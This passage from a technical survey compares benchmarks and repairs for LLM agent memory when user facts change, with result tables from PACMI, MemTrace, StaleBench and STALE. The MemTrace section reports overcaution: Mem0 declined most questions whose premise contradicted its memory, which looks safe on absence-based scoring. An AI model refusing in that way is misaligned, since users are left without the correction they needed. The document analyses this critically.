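| Linked notes, based on A-Mem | 100 | 71 | 100 | 1 |
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 0 |

The separate verdicts are useful because most wrong answers did not reuse obsolete memory. With similarity search, at most 30 of 77 wrong answers did, and with linked notes, at most one of 29. An agent can fail a false-premise question without using the old fact, for instance by giving current advice but not pointing out the user's mistake. A single accuracy score would not distinguish such failures from obsolete reuse, and a score for obsolete reuse alone would miss most of the wrong answers.

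Correcting an outdated premise isn't always enough either. In one of PACMI's three errors, the question assumed that the user lived in London. The agent said that this was out of date, but not that the user now lived in San Francisco. Its answer was incomplete, even though it resisted the premise and avoided obsolete memory.

### What explains PACMI's lead?

PACMI answered 297 questions correctly, compared with 271 for linked notes. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes entirely from the false-premise questions. Without the premise checker, PACMI's score on those questions falls from 97 to 50, below the 71 for linked notes, so the validity states alone do not explain the lead. Much of the lead comes from the checker, an extra model call that the other methods lacked. It detects the mistake and flags it for the answering model to correct.

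The checker classified all 300 questions correctly, but the test was fairly easy. Every false-premise question directly assumed an outdated value, every historical question explicitly asked about the past, and the system had already sorted the facts into outdated and current ones.

The evidence for cascading invalidation is weaker. Removing it raised the number of errors from 3 to 11. Of the 14 questions that only one version answered correctly, the full system got 11 and the reduced version got 3. If both were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5.7% of the time, so the difference narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

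The effect is small partly because each case had only six old memories and the system could retrieve five entries. The new evidence was among them for 98.7% of questions, so the answering model usually saw the current fact whether or not the other entries were labeled correctly. The measure of obsolete reuse also covers only the old fact directly replaced by the new evidence, and does not separately check whether an answer relies on the old commute.

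The benchmark's designers also supplied the links between memories. In a real memory store, the system would have to work out that a note about commuting depends on an address, and it would sometimes get this wrong. Every memory the benchmark links to a changed fact is affected by the change, so the test cannot show whether the system invalidates too much. For example, a user who moves away from Sydney may still want to hear about a restaurant there when visiting friends.

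The judge also needs more validation, because DeepSeek-v4-pro both wrote and judged the answers. The paper reports no comparison with human judgments, which would be especially useful for borderline cases of contrast and reuse.

### The cost of forgetting too much

The simplest way to avoid obsolete reuse is to remove old facts. In one design in the PACMI experiment, a language model rewrote a memory whenever new evidence contradicted it. The agent using this design answered every current question correctly but only 42 of the 100 historical ones. In one case, the model changed a user's profession from accountant to data scientist. When the user later asked what they had done before data science, the agent replied that the earlier profession was unspecified.

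Hiding old memories has a similar effect. When PACMI's designers excluded superseded and historical-only memories from retrieval for all questions, the system still answered every current question correctly and never reused obsolete memory. The share of outdated or affected entries retrieved for current and false-premise questions fell from 34% to 20%. But accuracy on historical questions fell from 100% to 36%. On a test with only current questions, this version would have scored at least as well as the original.

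Memora's questions mostly concern what is currently true, so a high FAMA score does not show that an agent can still answer questions about the past. Memora's memory trace could support such questions because it includes earlier states. For a question about the user's taste before session 103, the James Stewart entry would produce a presence criterion instead of an absence criterion.

An agent can also forget facts because they are old, even if they are still valid. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) tested a memory with a fixed budget, from which a language model removed lower-priority content. Accuracy on questions about the earliest part of the history was 96% after three weeks and 72% after nine. At three weeks, this was the best memory design in the main comparison, so a test that ended then would have missed the problem.

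A third way to forget too much is to apply a change too widely. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, give the example of a user who wants to learn Python, considers a course and then rejects it. The agent should stop suggesting that course but should not conclude that the user has lost interest in Python. In another of their examples, Mira leaves her job at Acme for one at Beryl, and an older memory records that Beryl is in Lyon. An agent that discarded everything from before the job change could no longer say which city her employer is in.

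### Keeping the history and choosing from it

These examples suggest keeping old facts in the store and deciding for each question whether to use them. *CALM* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) calls a memory relevant if it concerns the subject of the question, valid if the evidence still supports it, and eligible if the agent should use it for that question. When a user has moved from Seattle to Boston, the Seattle address is relevant to both "Where do I live?" and "Where did I live before?" It is no longer valid as a current address, but it is eligible for the second question.

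Li and Li's system, RD-Forget, puts this idea into practice. It keeps all the original observations in an archive and builds a new selection of evidence for every question:

1. A language model reads the history with the question in view and extracts the relevant facts, including ones that later facts have replaced.
2. It assigns each fact a slot made up of a subject, a relation and a scope, such as Mira's employer. Only a fact in the same slot can supersede another, so the new job replaces Acme without affecting the location of Beryl.
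3. The system excludes superseded facts from the evidence for a current question but allows them for a question about the past or about how something changed.
4. Another model call ranks the eligible facts, and the system passes as many as fit within 2,048 tokens to the answering model.

Li and Li tested variants of the system with GPT-5.6-Luna on 86 LoCoMo questions, 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts and 100 FactConsolidation questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

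| Version | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | FactConsolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9 | 93.6 | 74.0 |
| Replaced facts stay active | 68.6 | 60.3 | 51.0 |
| Facts extracted without seeing the question | 77.9 | 82.1 | 56.0 |
| Superseded facts never eligible | 88.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 |

Leaving replaced facts active did the most damage in all three tests, which is good evidence that the selection step needs to exclude them. Knowing the question in advance helped considerably.

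The last row is harder to interpret. The system lost only three questions on LoCoMo and two on LongMemEval. Losses this small could be chance, since two runs of the full system differed by two questions on LoCoMo and three on FactConsolidation. The nine-point loss on FactConsolidation is larger, but that test asks for the latest version of each fact, so the system shouldn't need superseded versions. Li and Li note that their switches can also alter which facts the first step extracts, which may explain some of the loss.

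This variant also understates the loss from deletion, because the archive stays intact and the first step can still extract an old fact from it directly. Li and Li do not report a separate score for historical questions, so their results support selective forgetting more strongly than they support the claim that the system preserves access to the past.

RD-Forget outperformed two other memory methods, ACE and ReasoningBank, in every comparison across four models. However, those two methods were designed mainly to accumulate lessons from tasks, so they are not the strongest baselines for a test of changing facts. RD-Forget also recognises historical questions partly from task-type labels, which real users' questions would not have. It also rereads the stored history for each question, which could require a lot of computation over several months.

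Keeping old facts available can also cause errors. Spencer compared two ways of showing a fact's history to the answering model. When past values appeared in the same passage of prose as the current one, the agent answered 79 of 81 questions correctly. When each version was a separate entry with its own dates, it answered 72 correctly. Spencer attributes the difference to obsolete values reappearing in the answering model's input. Dates in the database are therefore not enough if the answering model has to work out how several similar entries relate.

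### Scoring the past and present separately

A benchmark can check for obsolete reuse and over-forgetting by asking for both the old and the current value of a changed fact. *A-TMA* (2026) describes a test that asks these two questions about each of 40 changed facts per simulated user. An agent that always gives the newest value can get only half of the questions right, and so can one that never updates.

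*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind of question, called a trajectory question, which asks how a fact changed over time. The benchmark covers 20 simulated users and 835 items, of which 635 are real facts about the users and 200 test missing or false information. It repeats the questions at up to eight points as the history grows, which gives 15,422 questions for each of 13 system configurations.

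The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the last two points, when the histories are longest. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B received the history in their prompts, while the other configurations retrieved information for GPT-4o-mini.

| Configuration | Current | Historical | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG-v2 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 13.4 |
| SimpleMem | 43.8 | 44.8 | 17.3 |
| Mem-T | 40.4 | 47.3 | 19.8 |
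| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7 | 47.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 32.7 | 44.2 | 6.7 |
| Mem0 | 31.5 | 29.7 | 8.2 |

HippoRAG-v2, which searches a graph of connected facts, did best on current and historical questions, but Mem-T did best on trajectory questions. Qwen3.5-35B answered 49.0% of trajectory questions correctly at the first two points and only 6.7% at the last two. An agent can evidently give either the old or the new value when asked for it, without being able to describe the change.

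Nine of the 13 configurations scored higher on historical questions than on current ones at the end. This is weak evidence that failing to update is a bigger problem than losing the past, because 348 of the 635 facts never change. For those facts, a question about an earlier state doesn't require the agent to distinguish an old value from a new one. Scores on the 213 facts that the benchmark classes as dynamic would be better evidence.

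Trajectory answers are also harder to judge. A second judge rescored a sample of answers. Among questions about dynamic facts, it disagreed with the first judge about correctness on 6 of 24 trajectory questions but only 1 of 46 current and historical questions.

MemTrace also shows how an overcautious agent can look safe. When users asked about things they had never mentioned, Mem0 correctly declined to answer 99.3% of the time. But when a question's premise contradicted its memory, Mem0 declined 82.5% of the time and resolved the contradiction correctly only 14.6% of the time. With Gemini 3 Flash writing the answers, the latter figure rose to 59.8%, so much of the caution came from the answering model. These premises may never have been true, but they raise the same scoring problem as outdated facts. A refusal meets any criterion that a fact be absent from the answer, even when the user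 needed a correction.

### Rewriting the James Stewart criterion

The film criterion could test use instead of mention if it read:

> Does the response treat James Stewart as a current favourite of the user, either by saying so or by using that preference as a reason for its recommendation? Answer no if it mentions him only to describe a past taste or a change in taste.

The expected answer is still no. Here is how the two versions would treat four replies to the request for a classic film:

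| Reply | Original, read literally | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "*Mildred Pierce*, since you now prefer Joan Crawford to James Stewart." | Fails | Passes |
| "*Vertigo*, since you like James Stewart." | Fails | Fails |
| "*The Ice Follies of 1939*, since you like Joan Crawford." | May fail if the judge knows the cast | Passes |
| "*Vertigo*." | May fail if the judge knows the cast | Unclear |

A judge can assess the first three replies almost entirely from their text, because each one gives a reason. Seeing the user's request, the old preference and the statement that replaced it would still help the judge recognise a question about the past and check that the reply describes the change correctly.

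The last reply gives no reason, so the judge would also need the film's cast and some evidence of why the agent chose it. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses a control that could help. The model answers the same question without access to memory, and a judge compares the two answers. If an agent suggests Stewart's films about as often without memory as with it, the suggestion is probably a coincidence. If the agent suggests them much more often with memory, the old preference may be influencing its choice.

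This comparison works only over repeated requests, since one matching title proves little. Removing all the memory also removes the user's liking for Crawford, so a closer comparison would remove only the entries about Stewart. (Experiments that swap individual pieces of evidence follow the same logic.)

The rewritten criterion is harder to apply, because deciding whether an answer uses a preference takes more interpretation than checking whether it mentions one. Before relying on the criterion, an evaluator should have people label examples of reuse, contrast, history and coincidence, then measure the judge's errors on each kind.

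Some absence criteria should still prohibit any mention. If a user asks an assistant to delete a former partner's name and never mention it again, the reply "I know you don't want to hear about Sam any more" violates that request, even though it treats the relationship as past.

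## Does the error arise in storage, retrieval or answering?

A judge can establish that an answer reused an obsolete fact, but not why it happened. Suppose the website deadline has moved to April 20 and the agent still replies "March 15". At least three faults could produce that reply:

- **Storage:** the agent never saved the April date, or saved it and later lost it.
- **Retrieval:** the store holds both dates, but the search returned only March 15.
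- **Answering:** the search returned both dates, and the answering model chose the wrong one.

Errors in storage, retrieval and answering need different fixes. Better search cannot find a date that the agent never saved, and if the search misses a saved date, a better answering model won't help. Correct answers can also be misleading. An agent that retrieves both the old and new dates and picks one at random will be right half the time, and an accuracy score would count those answers as handling the change.

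### What to record at each stage

To locate the fault, an evaluator needs three records for every question:

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Storage | Which versions of the fact the store holds, and whether it marks the old one as replaced |
| Retrieval | Which versions reach the prompt, and in what order |
| Answering | Which version the answer uses |

Some benchmarks already keep part of this record. The judge in *MemConflict* (2026) records the rank of the first retrieved memory that supports the correct answer, or 0 if there is none. This distinguishes an update that was not retrieved from one that was retrieved but ignored, but it doesn't show whether an obsolete version was also retrieved.

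*HaluMem* (2025) scores extraction, updating and question answering separately. *MemReader* (2026) gives results on this benchmark for Zep, a memory service built on the open-source system Graphiti. Zep made 47.3% of the updates correctly, omitted 52.3% and got fewer than 1% wrong. It answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, but a developer could not tell from that figure alone that nearly all the failed updates were omissions.

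*A-TMA* scores all three stages on 800 questions about current and previous facts. Here are five of the systems it tested:

| System | Old and new versions both in the store | Retrieved evidence supports the requested version | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.7% | 30.2% | 18.8% |
| InsideOut | 100% | 23.9% | 11.7% |
| Graphiti/Zep | 100% | 71.1% | 52.4% |
| SeCom | 99.0% | 86.4% | 65.5% |
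| A-Mem | 100% | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Mem0 answered badly because it almost never kept both versions. InsideOut also answered badly, because it kept both versions but rarely retrieved the right one. SeCom usually retrieved the right evidence but lost about 20 points at the answering stage. The answering model, Qwen2.5-3B, is very small, so a stronger model would probably lose less there.

Which stage is weakest depends on the test. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them. On LoCoMo, average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the search method, whereas the writing method changed it by only 3 to 8 points. Most failures appeared at retrieval. But LoCoMo has no category for changed facts, so there is seldom an outdated memory that conflicts with the one retrieved. *MemSyco-Bench*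 (2026), which uses cases where memory can mislead, instead describes failures in answering. The retrieved memory is usually relevant, but the model misjudges what role it should play. For example, an old preference can influence a recommendation even when the agent acknowledges the new one.

*MemDoctor* (2026) gave a language model the full record of each of 215 failures and asked what went wrong. In 74% of cases, the first diagnosis placed the error in the answering stage. Excluding yes-or-no questions, repairs based on these diagnoses fixed 32% of the failures, while telling the model to answer again step by step fixed 31%. An early version that checked one stage at a time fixed 60%.

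One of its cases suggests why. The experimenters deleted a number from a stored record, which then said only that warehouse positioning cuts lead time "by a significant amount". The agent gave that answer, and because it matched the record, the model found no error. A separate check detected that the amount was missing from the record, and the system recovered it from the original conversation.

### Notes that lose the update

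*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence about storage. It tested models on the 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts under two conditions. In one, the model had the relevant sessions in its prompt. In the other, it read one session at a time, rewrote its notes after each, and answered from the notes alone, which were limited to 300 characters.

| Model | Sessions in the prompt | Own notes |
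|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

The same model answered the same questions both times, so most of the loss must come from the notes. In Patel's examples, the update is missing altogether. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her.

Patel tested whether 300 characters of notes, only a few sentences, was too little space to keep the facts, using GPT-4.1-mini on 25 questions. Lengthening the history from about two sessions to 48 reduced accuracy from 68% to 28%, and making the notes 24 times larger left it at 28%. The extra space changed what the agent wrote, but four answers improved and four got worse. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The added sessions were also unrelated to the facts in question, so the experiment measures the effect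 of distraction, not of more frequent updates.

Training helped a little. After reinforcement learning on invented histories, Qwen2.5-3B answered 13 of the 78 questions correctly from its notes, up from 7. This was a single run, and it rewarded the current value without using the option in Patel's software to penalise an obsolete one.

Patel also cites OpenAI's report that ChatGPT's new memory system succeeded on 75.1% of an internal test of updating outdated context, up from 9.4% in 2024. OpenAI has not released the test, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the remaining failures began in storage.

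### Swapping one statement

In October 2026, Poikarayil and colleagues examined the answering stage using FactConsolidation, in which later, invented facts replace earlier ones. Their shorter history has 455 numbered statements and 100 questions. For 74 questions, it also contains one obsolete version of the fact. They retrieved statements by keyword search and varied how much evidence Qwen2.5-7B received.

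| Evidence | Average number of statements | All questions | With an obsolete version | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4.2 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 8.6 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 tokens | 17.0 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 tokens | 33.6 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

The evidence for every question contained both the newest statement and the obsolete one at every size, even at 64 tokens. Retrieval therefore did not lose the update, and adding evidence did not introduce the competing value. More evidence seems to have made an already difficult choice between the two harder. On a longer history of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% to 58% between the smallest and largest amounts of evidence.

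In this comparison, questions with an obsolete version could still be harder for some other reason. To isolate the effect, Poikarayil and colleagues gave the model exactly four statements for each of the 74 questions. In one condition, these were the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements. They told the model in the prompt that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

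| Model | Newest and three unrelated | Newest, obsolete and two unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 33 of 74 (44.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |

Replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete one of similar length turned 50 correct answers into wrong ones across the two models, and all 50 gave the obsolete value. No wrong answer became correct. This is strong evidence that an obsolete statement causes more errors than an unrelated one, at least for these two models.

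The absolute scores depend heavily on the prompt. With an earlier version that encouraged Qwen2.5 to reply "UNKNOWN" when unsure, the same swap reduced accuracy from 52.7% to 12.2%. Poikarayil and colleagues developed the final prompt on the test questions, but they used it unchanged for both sets of statements, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

A more serious problem is that the obsolete values often matched what the models had learned in training. In this test, Japan's official language changes from Japanese to Swedish, and Tony Blair's spouse changes from Cherie Blair to Alan Jay Lerner. With no statements to read, Qwen2.5 correctly answered none of the 74 questions about changed facts but 19 of the other 26. It may have answered with the old values because they were true.

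World knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because both models accepted all 74 invented facts when the obsolete statement was absent. But it may have made the models more likely to use the obsolete statement, and a model has no such knowledge about when a user's website is due. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the facts or using unfamiliar names, and either experiment would help show how far the result applies to personal memory.

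### Listing the candidates first

A model can fail to use the right statement even when it is in the prompt. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) compared three ways for GPT-4o-mini to answer FactConsolidation questions from the same ten retrieved statements.

| Procedure | Average over four history lengths | Longest history |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
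| The model lists the matching facts, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then ordinary code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the gain came from making the model find every matching fact before choosing between them. Once it had that list, it could usually compare the numbers itself. Handing the choice to code added only 2.0 points on average and nothing on the longest history. These results point to a different weakness from the one suggested by the title of an earlier version of the paper, *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. The direct procedure also used a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, so part of the 10.8-point gain might come from that.

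The gain did not carry over to LongMemEval, where the direct procedure correctly answered 29 of 45 questions about changed facts and the list-based one answered 26. That difference could easily be chance. One of the questions the list-based procedure got wrong was about the previous value, which a rule that always picks the newest value cannot return.

### The same first result, 66 points apart

StaleBench measures what happens between the store and the answer. Murshed took 892 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for or who runs a company. Of these, 468 were used for testing and the rest for tuning. A program adds each version of a fact to the store in chronological order, then asks for the current value.

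The benchmark scores the search results in two main ways:

- **Current@k** is the share of questions for which the top k results include the current version. Current@1 therefore requires the first result to be current.
- **Contamination@k** is the share for which the top k results include both a current and an obsolete version of the fact.

Ordinary similarity search ranked an obsolete version of a fact first for 53% of the questions and the current version first for 46%. It almost never returned the wrong subject. Most of the facts had only two versions, so this split is close to what one would expect if the search could not distinguish between them.

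Murshed then built two memory designs that differ only in that one keeps every version of a fact and the other overwrites the old version when a new one arrives. Both recognise the name in the question, look up the stored versions of the relevant fact and put the newest first. They return the same first result for all 468 questions, so any difference in the answers must come from the other four results in the prompt.

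| | Keeps every version | Overwrites old versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current@1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Contamination@5 | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no dates shown | 32.7% correct | 98.3% correct |
| GLM-4.6, no dates shown | 68.4% correct | 97.9% correct |
| Qwen2.5-14B, dates shown | 98.3% correct | 98.3% correct |
| GLM-4.6, dates shown | 95.7% correct | 97.2% correct |

A developer looking only at current@1 would consider the two designs equal, although one leads to three times as many correct answers with Qwen. Contamination@5 distinguishes the designs, but it can't distinguish a search that returns only "March 15" from one that returns only "April 20", because both score 0. Murshed therefore always reports it alongside current@k.

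The fault behind the 32.7% lies in the handover from retrieval to answering, not in the answering model. The memory system used dates to sort the results but left them out of the prompt, so the model received two contradictory statements with nothing to indicate which was newer. A simple count of "retrieved but not used" would miss this.

Qwen did worse than guessing because it tended to use whichever statement came last. It was right 99.1% of the time when given only the current statement, 85.0% when one obsolete statement came before the current one, and 31.4% when the obsolete statement came after. Sorting results newest first puts the obsolete ones closest to the question. GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to order, scoring 63.7% with the obsolete statement first and 59.2% with it last, but it still lost more than a third of its accuracy.

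These results make the world-knowledge problem in FactConsolidation look less serious, since both versions of each StaleBench fact were true at some point. Without any retrieved text, Qwen2.5-14B could name the current value for only 8.8% of the questions. When given dates and one obsolete statement, it scored 92.5% or 97.0%, depending on the order. Qwen3-14B scored somewhat lower, 87.8%, on invented facts with numbered statements. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but models of this size seem able to resolve most simple conflicts if they can see which statement is newer.

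### How four memory systems failed

Murshed also ran three existing memory systems, Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem, on 150 of the facts. A fourth, ERASE, had no fixed release to install, so Murshed rebuilt it from its paper. Qwen2.5-14B answered every question from the top five memories, without dates. In the table, memories are judged by their text, and the second column gives the model that maintained the store.

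| System | Store maintained by | Current version first | Contamination@5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | No model | 46.0% | 0.973 | 57.3% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | Qwen2.5-14B | 48.0% | 0.947 | 62.7% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | Qwen2.5-14B | 57.3% | 0.593 | 72.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | Qwen2.5-14B | 34.7% | 0.947 | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid entries first | Qwen2.5-14B | 83.3% | 0.120 | 89.3% |
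| LangMem | Qwen2.5-14B | 77.3% | 0.173 | 83.3% |
| LangMem | GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 0.753 | 61.3% |
| ERASE | Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 0.100 | 86.7% |
| ERASE | GLM-4.6 | 95.3% | 0.060 | 98.0% |

Mem0 no longer updates memories when it takes in new text. The older release still did, but in the newer one all 857 operations were additions. According to Mem0's documentation, this is deliberate, because overwriting sometimes erased key information from the original fact and deletion removed information that would have been useful later.

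That concern is reasonable, because agents that delete old facts often fail on questions about the past. But the new design leaves the answering model to sort out the contradictions. The company reports scores of 91.6 on LoCoMo and 93.4 on LongMemEval, although neither benchmark is a good test of whether agents reuse obsolete facts.

The older release had a subtler fault, in which an update sometimes gave a memory the new version's identifier but left the old text in place. When Murshed scored results by identifier, the current version came first for 91.3% of the questions, but scoring by text reduced this to 57.3%. An evaluator who checks only the store's identifiers can therefore badly overestimate how current its contents are. With GLM-4.6 and a modified extraction prompt, the updates did rewrite the text, and both scoring methods gave 79.3%.

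Graphiti marked as invalid 157 of the 179 facts that the history replaced, but its default search still returned invalid facts alongside valid ones. For 96 of the 150 questions, it ranked an invalid fact above a valid one. Moving the valid facts to the top, with no further model calls, raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

**LangMem** rewrote old memories reasonably well with Qwen, but with GLM-4.6 it merged them into career histories that listed one team after another. A quarter of the top memories mentioned a year after 2020, when the data ends, so the model had evidently added facts from its training. Although some of these facts were true, adding them made the store unreliable as a record of what the agent had been told.

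**ERASE** retrieves the five stored facts closest to each new statement, and a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6, it gave the best result of the four. With Qwen, it deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention, and for 13% of the facts, no version remained in the results.

All four systems did worse when later statements used a short name, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Correct answers fell from 72.0% to 50.0% for the older Mem0 and from 98.0% to 81.3% for ERASE with GLM-4.6. A system that fails to link two statements to the same person will not replace the earlier one with the later one.

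These results are better for diagnosing faults than for choosing a product. StaleBench uses short template sentences about public figures, whereas Mem0's standard prompt tells the model to extract facts about the user. GLM-4.6 followed that instruction literally and saved nothing from 307 of 329 statements. Results also vary between tests. *A-TMA* found that Mem0 almost never kept both versions of a fact, while Murshed found that a newer release of Mem0 kept everything. The difference in releases could explain this, so anyone publishing a score should name the version tested.

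### Comparing the repairs

The next table shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on all 468 test facts with each of the main repairs. Showing dates is itself a repair, and the last column combines it with each of the others.

| Repair | Current@1 | Contamination@5 | Accuracy, no dates | Accuracy, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search alone | 0.464 | 0.974 | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Reranking by date | 0.925 | 0.974 | 32.9% | 95.7% |
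| Overwriting | 0.972 | 0.000 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Marking as invalid | 0.972 | 0.000 | not reported | not reported |

**Reranking by date** takes the closest matches and moves the newest to the top. It doubled current@1 but made Qwen's answers worse, because the obsolete versions stayed in the prompt and now came last. Reversing the order, so that the newest version came last, raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.9% to 70.3%. Reranking raised GLM-4.6's accuracy slightly, from 61.1% to 67.7%, even with the newest version first. Because the method compared only the two closest matches, current@1 fell from 0.967 for facts with two versions to 0.533 for facts with more.

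Showing the model dates is the simplest fix and was nearly as effective as overwriting in this test, but the memory store must record reliable dates and return them. Neither Mem0 release returns the date from which a fact was valid, and Graphiti's default search discards it. Dates are not always enough, as Spencer's experiment with separate dated entries showed.

**Overwriting** removes the contradiction, so the order of the results no longer matters, but it is hard to recognise that a new statement replaces an old one. The 0.972 in the table comes from matching full names against a list. With short names, this method's current@1 fell to 0.169. A more flexible name matcher reached 0.714, and applying it to the question too raised the score to 0.831.

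Matching with a language model worked less well than one might expect. GLM-4.6 scored 0.846 with full names and 0.459 with short ones, mostly because it left statements about the same fact separate. It had no list of names, though, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

Marking old facts as invalid was just as accurate as overwriting them when the system matched facts well, and it kept the old versions for questions about the past. It also lets the system undo the mistake if it wrongly decides that one fact replaces another. However, it needed about twice the storage (995 entries compared with 467). Marking seems the better default for a personal assistant, provided that search takes the marks into account.

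These repairs also rely on different evidence about time, with reranking depending on the recorded dates and overwriting on the order in which statements arrive. When Murshed shuffled the dates, reranking's current@1 fell from 0.925 to 0.484 and overwriting was unaffected. Shuffling the arrival order reduced overwriting's current@1 from 0.972 to 0.472 without affecting reranking.

The second problem could easily occur. Suppose the April deadline is already in the store, and the user then forwards an old email that mentions March 15. An agent that always keeps the latest arrival will replace the correct April date with March 15. Contamination@5 will still be 0, because the store holds only one version, and the answering model will receive no sign of a conflict. Overwriting only when the new statement has a later date prevents this, but it only works if the dates are right. Marking by order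 of arrival makes the same mistake, although the April date remains recoverable.

*A-TMA* combines several of these ideas. It keeps old versions, links them to their replacements, and labels each retrieved memory as current or historical before passing it to the answering model. Adding it to Graphiti raised accuracy on questions about conflicting facts from 48.0% to 72.0%. Adding it to A-Mem raised accuracy on those questions by less than five points, from 81.2%. In Graphiti, the method also improved retrieval. The retrieved evidence supported the requested version for 80.9% of questions, up from 71.1%, so the gain in accuracy cannot all be attributed to the labels. Giving the model the same retrieved memories with and without labels would measure the labels' effect directly.

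## What if a change is never stated outright?

Overwriting an old memory or marking it as invalid works only if the system detects that something has replaced it. This is fairly easy with the website deadline, because the user eventually says "April 20". But people often mention a change without saying what it affects. For example, someone who cycles to work may mention a broken leg but never bring up the commute.

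In implicit invalidation, a later statement makes an earlier memory false or unusable without the user saying so. *STALE* defines it by two conditions. The later statement must be incompatible, given ordinary knowledge of the world, with a belief that the earlier one supported, and the user must not have negated or corrected that belief outright. A remark like "I no longer cycle" would therefore disqualify a case.

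### The same attribute or a different one

The benchmark has two types of case, depending on whether both statements concern the same attribute of the user:

| | Earlier statement | Later statement |
|---|---|---|
| Type I: same attribute | The user lives in Seattle | The user has signed a lease and is setting up utilities in Portland |
| Type II: different attribute | The user cycles to work every day | The user has broken a leg playing basketball |

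In the Type I example, both statements are about where the user lives, and the agent only has to know that most people have one home. In the Type II example, a change in the user's health affects their commute, and neither statement mentions the connection. Similarity search is poorly suited to this because "How should I get to work?" resembles the cycling memory and has little in common with the injury.

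It isn't always clear whether a conclusion is an inference or a guess. In another of STALE's Type II examples, a user who had got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds that relentless dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be on a long holiday in the desert, so a careful agent might reasonably ask whether they have moved.

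### Deciding what no longer holds

Absence criteria are harder to write for these cases. Memora's trace records each deletion, so the criteria follow from it. When a user breaks a leg, there is no deletion to record, so someone has to work out what the injury changes. "Does the response recommend cycling to work?" is an obvious criterion, and the expected answer is no. It is less clear whether the agent should also stop suggesting cycling gear, since the user still owns a bike and probably still likes riding it.

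A new statement may also invalidate an old belief only temporarily. If the user has to wear a cast for six weeks, cycling may be good advice again by the summer, and the user may never mention that the leg has healed. STALE therefore uses a language model to estimate the latest date on which the new statement would still limit the answer. For a stated period such as six weeks, the model calculates the end date, and for a move to another city it chooses a date far in the future. Another check then confirms that the old belief is still invalid when the question is asked.

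People don't always agree about such dependencies either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, had annotators label part of a set of 50 cases in which one change affects other facts. The annotators agreed perfectly on how many steps separated a change from its consequences, but their kappa for the type of dependency was only 0.56. The researchers did not record how many cases both annotators labelled, so the kappa is only a rough indication.

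STALE gives its judge the old statement, the new one and an explanation of why they conflict, rather than fixed absence criteria. The judge then decides whether each answer respects the change. It can therefore fail an answer that suggests a cycling route without mentioning the old habit, but this method relies much more on the judge's discretion than asking whether a reply mentions the library.

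### Three questions about each change

STALE has 400 scenarios, half of each type. Language models wrote the two statements in each scenario and turned them into conversations, and the researchers reviewed and edited the statements and questions. The conversations sit among 48 unrelated sessions, in histories of about 150,000 tokens. Each scenario has three questions, or probes, which makes 1,200 in total:

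- A **direct question** asks whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to the office.
- A **presupposing question** takes the old belief for granted, for example by requesting a new scenic route for the user's daily ride.
- A **request for help** mentions neither statement but depends on the change. The user might have a meeting at the office tomorrow and ask for the best way to get there.

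The next table shows the percentage of answers that passed. The first four systems are language models with the history in their prompts, and the last three are memory agents that use GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct: Type I | Direct: Type II | Presupposing: Type I | Presupposing: Type II | Help: Type I | Help: Type II | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
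| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
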